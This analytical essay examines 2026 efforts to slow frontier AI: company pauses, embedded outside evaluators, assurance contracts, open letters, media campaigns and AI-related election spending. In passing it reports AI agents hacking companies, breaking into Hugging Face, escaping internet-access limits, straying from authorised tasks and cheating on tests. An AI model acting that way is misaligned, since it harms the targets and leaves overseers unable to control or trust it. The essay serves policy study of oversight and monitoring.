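In November 2026 Amodei used several of these powers at once. He delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.) According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws.

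Anthropic is also trying out a rule that staff must wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on making the next one more capable. If Anthropic trained a new model every 120 days and could make no progress without the latest one, this wait would make each cycle 12% longer. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a law would make it 50–75% longer. The real effect is smaller at present because people and older models keep working during the wait, but it would grow as AI took over more of the research.

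Publishing incidents is easy apart from the embarrassment, but companies have not done it consistently. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google knew early enough, a prompt report might have led OpenAI to check its own tests before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

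### How much time a lone pause buys

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The frontier does not advance for three months while the rival catches up, and then the rival advances it. When the first company starts again, it is three months behind. A lone pause therefore delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter, so a company with no lead cannot delay it by pausing alone.

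The same rule shows how much an agreement with rivals would help. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. The table assumes that the leader is three months ahead of its US rivals and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer.

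| Who stops for a year | Longest delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| The leading company alone | 3 months |
| All US frontier companies | 9 months |
| All US and Chinese frontier companies | 12 months |

The real delay could be longer if rivals depend on copying the leader. It could also be shorter, because a company that pauses training can keep buying chips and improving its methods, then train faster when it resumes.

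A six-week delay also looks small beside METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their old rate. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the average rate for that year would still be about 1.7 times the old one. The company would have to stop progress for nearly half the year to bring the average down to the old rate.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission that a lone pause would mainly change which company is in front. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

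### What else a pause can buy

A pause can make the company's own next model safer even if rivals keep developing more capable ones. If that model accounts for a quarter of the total risk, and the extra safety work halves the risk from it, the total falls by an eighth. The gain could disappear if a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his estimate of the gaps between companies, no company could gain that much time by acting alone.

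A costly pause is also evidence to outsiders that the company believes its own warnings. Amodei announced his delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors could most easily have punished the company for it.

Other companies may then follow the example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts people. Being ahead gives a company's example more force, but Amodei concedes that it also speeds up the whole field.

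### The pauses of 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Part of this change is justified, since a company without a lead cannot delay the frontier by pausing alone. But the old promise also protected people from Anthropic's own models, whether or not the company had a lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the new policy among the signs that Anthropic was less cautious than it claimed. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the delayed release of Mythos.

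Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work later in the year. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
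| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It shelved the release |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

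OpenAI stopped mostly because its systems had already misbehaved. Its September pause came after an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access, and GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, which makes it a better example of precaution.

The interruptions were also short. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released the next version, Astra 6.2, by late November, so the public waited less than two months longer for a new Astra. In every case the company itself decided when it was safe to continue.

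### Who agreed with Amodei, and what they have done

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing training enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up, but not halting it. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

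His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have. Some bank supervisors have similar access to banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

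Sam Altman, one of several industry leaders who supported the call, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning about commercial pressure but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. As the leader, it would benefit most from a slowdown that kept every company in its current place.

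Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

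Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is redacted because it would help malicious actors or commercial rivals. Those rivals might need the same information to decide whether to slow down.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects. The team will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and may publicly explain what it could not examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that this is not the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the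 scheme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

Even limited access is a real change, because outsiders used to mainly test finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo gets work from such schemes, but the timing of the incident supports its argument. Evaluators inside a company can still only report what they find, and the chief executive decides whether to stop.

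OpenAI also published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, and proposed that companies use this measure, called perplexity, to pace progress. A shared measure would make it easier to agree on a speed limit. But perplexity measured after pretraining would miss gains from later training, so a company could obey the limit and still build a much more capable system.

### What stands in the way of a joint slowdown

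AI companies that make a safety agreement could face an expensive lawsuit under US competition law. As Felstead explains, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, the standard example. A joint pause might be treated this way because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

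Even a court that weighed the benefits of an agreement between rivals might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once refused to consider an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. AI companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damage they had caused. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

The companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, more if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and the most if the companies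 sign an agreement with each other. The notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

Official guidance might help, and the US agencies opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, commented that the agencies should ask whether cooperation hurts consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause might well do both, so guidance based on that test could leave it open to legal challenge. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

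Companies also need to know that their rivals have slowed down, since a developer could keep improving its models and call the work safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that is easier to check. Each company would have to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety and, with few exceptions, publish all the code and results that this share produces. Outside auditors would check the size of the share. A company that used that computing power for capabilities research would have to hand the results to its competitors.

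Developers in other countries limit how long a US slowdown can last. With a nine-month lead, US companies could work at half speed for 18 months before Chinese developers caught up. The total delay would be the same as from a nine-month pause, but it would build up gradually, and companies could change course if Chinese progress sped up. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei thinks, which would allow a longer slowdown.

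Duties to shareholders are a weaker obstacle than they sound. US courts seldom overrule directors who act in good faith and inform themselves properly, and a board can reasonably decide that a disaster would be bad for business. Anthropic's directors have even more legal room because the company is a public benefit corporation. The practical pressure comes from a falling share price and from staff who own shares, and directors may give in even when the law would protect them.

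### How an assurance contract would work

An assurance contract lets a company promise to slow down without the danger of going first. The promise binds the company only once enough others have made the same promise.

Suppose a company would gain 2 points from a joint slowdown, compared with racing on, and lose 5 points by slowing down alone. It thinks there is an even chance that the others will join. If it slows down without waiting for them to agree, it loses 1.5 points on average. If it signs an assurance contract, which commits it to slow down only if the others do too, it gains 1 point on average.

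A company might gain even more by racing while its rivals slow down, in which case it would prefer that they sign without it. The contract can remove that option by taking effect only if every company close to the frontier signs, but then any one of them can block it. A contract that leaves out a company three months behind the leader can delay the frontier by three months at most.

The nearest thing so far is Anthropic's offer of June 2026, which said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer does not name the companies that would have to join or the date they would stop. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who decides. Amodei could publish a draft with those details on his own and ask other chief executives which terms they would change.

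Such a contract would also help directors justify the slowdown to shareholders, since they could show that their main rivals were giving up the same amount of time. It would not stop a company from cheating once the slowdown began, so it would need auditors. It would also make the problem with competition law worse, because a signed promise between competitors is exactly the evidence a court would look for. Companies could avoid this by telling the government, separately and in public, that they would accept a legal limit if it bound all their rivals. The obligation would then come from a law, though passing it could take longer than the companies have.

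### Using a lead while rivals hold out

Until its rivals agree, a company with a lead can use it to do its own safety work, share what it learns, or ask governments for help. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, suggests how an imaginary responsible developer might divide its effort. Until AI greatly speeds up AI research, the developer keeps building more capable models and devotes most of its safety resources to preparation: warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and making its systems very hard to steal from. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is near the end of that period or already past it.

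A company with a three-month lead can use those months only once. If it pauses development too early, it may study models that differ from the dangerous ones, but if it waits too long, a rival may catch up first. It can share safety methods without having to decide when to pause. Suppose four companies each account for a quarter of the risk, and one finds a method that lowers its own share by a tenth. Total risk falls by 2.5% if it keeps the method to itself and by 10% if all four adopt it. The company loses little of its lead by publishing, unless the method also makes models more capable, as training with human feedback did.

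Asking the government for help uses up even less of the company's lead, but officials have to believe the company and not suspect it of trying to hold back its rivals. The chief executive should therefore show them the evidence, including incidents that embarrass the company and internal measurements of how fast its models are improving.

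## What can a person with access or a large audience achieve?

Someone who does not run an AI company can try to persuade the people who do, or persuade officials and voters to put pressure on them. This costs far less than buying a say in a frontier company, but listeners can refuse.

### Advising the people in charge

In a reply to Colbourn's *What would you do if you had a lot of money/power/influence* (2021), the forum user lincolnq proposed becoming the person AI leaders consult before they deploy a dangerous system. Under this plan, a rich person would donate to causes these leaders care about in order to be invited to the conferences and parties they attend. Someone already famous could use their fame to get the leaders' attention. The adviser would also hire the best people available to work full time on strategy, so that good advice was ready when a leader asked.

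lincolnq also listed ways the plan could fail, and events since 2021 have tested several of them. One fear was that leaders would get good advice and ignore it because a rival was close behind. This has largely come true. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of the leading companies, in an open letter that July, blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the fact that no lab could afford to slow down alone. Amodei and Altman already say they want the industry to slow down, so an adviser who convinced them of the danger would change little.

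There are also too many companies to advise. lincolnq expected to know which company or government would build AGI, or at least to narrow the list to a few, but several developers are now close to the frontier. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, and the leader of one trusts the adviser. If that leader follows advice half the time, and the advice is right half the time, the plan works one time in twenty. That could still be an excellent use of one person's time, because the plan requires few resources and a 5% chance of averting a catastrophe is worth a great deal.

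Secrecy has also been a problem, because an adviser cannot help with an incident that a company keeps quiet for months, as Google did with Gemini's hacks. But METR and Apollo Research now have staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI under formal agreements, which is the closest thing yet to lincolnq's team of advisers. A donor who wants influence may do better to fund such teams than to go to parties.

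Lack of time has not yet been a serious obstacle, since most of the companies' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks. It could become one if AI takes over most of the research. It is hard to tell whether leaders have received poor advice, because private conversations leave little public record. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 would have benefited from a warning that the staff would take his side.

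Even someone with excellent access may fail to persuade. According to Axios, Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, but President Trump still opposes a slowdown. An adviser has a better chance with requests that the listener can grant alone, such as letting in evaluators or publicly disclosing an incident. Another forum user suggested going to the government if a company refuses for reasons that seem irresponsible. That would probably end the adviser's access to the company, so it makes sense only when giving the government the information matters more than any future conversation with the company.

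### Three open letters

An open letter costs almost nothing and lets people without access make a public request. The table compares three such letters. The signature count for the 2025 letter comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The count for the 2026 letter comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a launch-day copy of the signature list.

| Letter | Request | Who signed |
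|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Every lab should pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Tens of thousands of people, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 people early on, including Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump |
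| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist; 267 signed anonymously |

The first two letters did not achieve their goals. No lab paused after the first, and Musk, who had signed it, founded xAI the same year. No major government has banned superintelligence since the second. Both letters may have made it easier for others to voice the same worry, but it is hard to separate their influence from that of increasingly capable models.

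The 2026 letter made a smaller request, for help building tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This attracted signatures from people who would have to obey a slowdown and could lose money from it, so their signatures are stronger evidence than a celebrity's. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day. He calls it the most important open letter in years, partly because it showed that such a request could win this much support inside the companies.

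The endorsements were a small concession. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that both companies had already called for a way to coordinate a slowdown in June, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Officials were also hearing other requests from the industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* notes that the letter came days after the same labs had championed openness. The two aims conflict because nobody can slow the use of a model that anyone can download.

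The dates give little support for crediting the letter with the activity in Congress that summer. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported a proposal for audits of frontier developers on 23 July, five days before the letter appeared. In September a group of House members from both parties urged their leaders to act, citing "warning shots" in the passage quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) likewise cites reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

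The letter's clearest influence has been on the language others use. Amodei, who had signed it, called his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed in the same words. A shared phrase can help rivals discuss the same proposal, but it doesn't commit any of them to act.

### The case for a film or an advertising campaign

A post on the blog The Counterfactual argues that media campaigns could use billions of dollars at once, because film studios and advertising agencies already know how to reach hundreds of millions of people. It cites a Yale poll from spring 2026 in which voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, while the cost of living scored 84%. Most Americans say they want AI regulated, so the post proposes spending money to make them care enough to vote on the issue or call their representative.

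According to the post, *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the dangers and promise of AI, earned $713,480 in US cinemas from roughly 64,000 tickets, whereas *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix.

Both figures need correcting. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, the film took $713,480 in its first four days and $1,271,825 in two weeks. The two-week total is about 114,000 tickets at the same ticket price. Box office understates the film's audience because it also began streaming on Peacock in May (When To Stream's *The AI Doc*, 2026). For *The Social Dilemma*, Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* claims more than 100 million viewers (people, not households) in 190 countries by 2025. The Streamable's *‘Enola Holmes’, ‘The Old Guard’, and ‘Project Power’ Saw 75+ Million Viewers* gives 38 million for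 the first 28 days, at a time when Netflix counted anyone who watched for at least two minutes.

The gap is still enormous, so the post is right that a streaming service can reach far more people than a short cinema run. Someone with a million followers could match *The AI Doc*'s cinema audience at almost no cost if one follower in nine watched a video.

Reaching a large audience is easier than showing that doing so made a difference. In 2023, 42 state attorneys general sued Meta. The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder appears in *The Social Dilemma*, says the film helped make the lawsuit possible, but the internal Meta research that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 is at least as plausible a cause.

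### What "The Day After" changed

The best-studied film of this kind is *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which the US network ABC showed on 20 November 1983. Between 80 and 100 million Americans watched it. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would.

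The film *The Day After* did not change many minds about policy. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. They found no great shift in views on nuclear weapons and no new protest movement. But people unexpectedly rallied behind President Reagan, whose policies the campaigners opposed.

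One reason may be that support had little room to grow. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, according to *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). According to Powell's master's thesis, expectations of nuclear war peaked that year and were already falling when the film appeared.

The film may have made people think more about nuclear war. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on their minds after the broadcast, but they felt less able to make a difference. They were also more likely to say they would do something to prevent it, though people often don't act on such intentions. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film, which suggests that the controversy around it mattered too, though other news that month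 may also have contributed.

These results partly support the case for a campaign about AI, which needs to raise the priority of an issue most people already agree on. They also suggest a film that only frightens people could leave them feeling helpless. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on a poll, carried by Boston 25 News, quotes a Minnesota truck driver who had *The Terminator* in mind and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A campaign should therefore give viewers something specific to do, such as calling a named official about a particular bill.

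President Reagan, who had the most power over US nuclear weapons, also watched *The Day After*, at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. The Counterfactual's post says the film shifted his thinking on disarmament, but the evidence from the time is weaker. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy, since Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. His secretary of state went on ABC straight after the film to present its message as the government's own. Officials who want to race ahead could likewise say that a film about AI shows why the United States must stay ahead of China.

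### Testing a campaign before paying for it

*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a list of proposals for donors, guesses that campaigns to raise awareness of AI risk could use about $500 million a year. The largest US public awareness campaign its author could easily find, against smoking, cost about $80 million a year. The author thinks spending as much as Coca-Cola, about $4 billion, would backfire.

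A commenter on The Counterfactual's post suggested asking for $1 million and six months to find out what works before planning how to spend $100 million. This is good advice even for someone in a hurry. The donor could show an advertisement to randomly chosen people and survey them a month later, along with a similar group who had not seen it. The donor would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 52%. At $10 a survey, that would cost $200,000. The donor could also ask respondents whether they had contacted an official.

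### Why concern rose in 2026

Americans have become more worried about AI, but much of the increase came before the alarming events of 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) finds that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Concern has kept rising among adults under 30, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited.

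A Quinnipiac poll shows a faster recent change. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Quinnipiac finished its interviews before *The AI Doc* opened and Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, so neither can explain the increases.

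Work and local disputes are more likely causes. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. People can have these worries without hearing a campaign about catastrophe, though campaigners may have drawn attention to them.

The Pew and Quinnipiac results above predate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they don't measure how much it worried the public. Polls in the autumn found high concern but used different questions. In the Associated Press poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep it under human control. The incidents had a more visible effect on politicians, who cited them when asking for new laws. An advocate with a large audience might therefore achieve the most just after an incident, if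 they already have a specific proposal to promote.

### The danger of a famous advocate

A celebrity can draw attention to an issue but can also make half the country suspicious of it. AI has not yet become a purely partisan issue in the United States. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that views did not closely follow party, and that most people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. In the Associated Press poll, few people thought either party handled AI better.

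Democrats already appear more worried about AI than Republicans, however. About three-quarters of Democrats in that poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. It also reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gives his supporters a reason to dismiss them.

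Suppose a famous Democrat campaigns for an AI slowdown, and support rises from 75% to 85% among Democrats but falls from 50% to 40% among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, their combined support stays at 62.5%. But only a minority of Republicans now support a slowdown, so Republican senators have less reason to vote for a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so the campaign could make a law less likely to pass.

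A well-known partisan may therefore do more good by paying for the campaign and letting people trusted by the other party speak. They should still disclose the funding, because hiding it would confirm the suspicion that the campaign was a trick. Which danger the campaign emphasizes also matters. In the October poll, 73% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, while only 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

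The Counterfactual's post proposes a coalition of people angry about surveillance, pollution, lost jobs and harm to children. It would be larger than any movement focused on AI takeover, but its members might be satisfied with cheaper electricity or stricter rules for chatbots. Someone who funds it to prevent a catastrophe should first get its leaders to support at least one measure that would affect frontier training, such as compulsory outside audits.

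## What does money achieve in elections and lawmaking?

Compulsory audits of AI companies would need a law, and donors can spend money at every stage of making one. They can pay lobbyists to ask for the law, lawyers to draft it and experts to advise the legislators who debate it. They can also pay for advertisements to help elect people who will vote for it. Advertising costs the most and attracts the most attention, but the other spending may achieve more.

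### What US law lets a donor pay for

| Route | What a donor may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Hire lobbyists, or give to a 501(c)(4) organisation, without limit | A charity that opts for fixed limits may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying |
| Model bills | Pay lawyers or a nonprofit to write a bill that legislators can introduce | Asking legislators to pass it counts as lobbying |
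| Expert staff | Fund fellowships for specialists in congressional offices and agencies | The donor may not top up a federal official's salary |
| Gifts to candidates | Give each federal candidate up to $3,500 per election | Companies may not give |
| Super PACs | Give or spend without limit | No coordination with candidates |

Foreign nationals who are not permanent US residents may not spend money on any federal, state or local election, even through a super PAC. They may still fund research and hire lobbyists, though the lobbyists may have to register as foreign agents. Companies with federal contracts may not give to federal candidates or super PACs, but their owners and staff may give their own money. Anthropic set up a committee for such gifts in April 2026. Employees may each give the committee up to $5,000 a year, and it passes the money on to candidates from both parties (Bloomberg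 Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

A ready-made bill is most useful to a legislator with few staff. Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), found that inexperienced and poorly resourced state legislators were the most likely to use bills from a business-backed group called ALEC. Nonprofits can likewise supply legislators with bills on AI safety. Encode and the Secure AI Project, for example, were among the groups that promoted California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

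Expert staff funded by a donor can influence many bills, including ones nobody foresaw when the donor gave the money. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, largely with money from Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy. Politico reported in 2023 that critics thought this gave one donor's worries too much weight in Washington. The fellows work for the office that hosts them, so a donor cannot count on them to push a particular bill.

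These routes are cheap compared with elections. AI committees spent about $27 million on a single New York primary in 2026, enough to employ 135 specialists for a year at $200,000 each. But expertise helps only if legislators want to use it, and a well-funded lobby often loses. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 policy issues and found that the side with more money had only a slight advantage, while defenders of existing policy had a large one.

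### Two rival networks in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First, which wants stricter rules, started a few months later under two former congressmen, one from each party.

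Both networks have a super PAC for each party. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

NDTV Profit reports these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
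| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

The two sums come to $117 million, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total for all AI super PACs at only $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger total probably includes state races and advertisements about issues. Public First's figure is also self-reported.

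### Why the win rates say little about influence

A committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. One that backs 40 candidates with a 97.5% chance each and eight with a 50% chance each should expect 43 winners out of 48, even if its money changes nothing. That is slightly better than Leading the Future's record.

The crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money supported candidates who lost.

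The national result also affected both AI networks. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First's Republicans did worse than its Democrats, so its win rate partly depends on how many candidates it backed from each party.

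Neither network put much money where it could have changed control of Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated just before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future and an allied committee then spent $4.8 million on a late attempt to keep Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, in office. Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

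Contested primaries are a better test, because the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat. Public First spent over $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. It also backed Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major state AI laws and will sit in the House. All three are useful allies for a group that wants regulation, but nobody knows whether they would have lost without its help.

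A candidate who wins with a network's help may still disagree with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He later endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a computer scientist and New York assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. He ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district, so the winner of the June primary was almost certain to take the seat. He proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch.

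Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to show other candidates that fighting the industry was unwise. Bores was the only candidate it opposed. An early advertisement warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Other advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with many government contracts.

Bores was already the underdog. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had the governor's support. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million to help Lasher. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, but May polls had him within four points, and some put him ahead.

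Lasher won on 23 June. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reports that he received 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%. Lasher had also called for AI regulation, and in his victory speech he promised not to take direction from either of the big AI companies interested in the race.

Reports of the spending differ widely. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* recorded figures partway through the race, and its *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gave fuller figures after the vote.

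| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | AI super PACs, partway through |
| WYSU, the day before the vote | Over $15 million for both sides together | | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The two main networks |
| NDTV Profit | $8 million | $15 million | The two main networks |
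| Transformer, after the vote | Over $8 million | Over $19 million | All AI super PACs |

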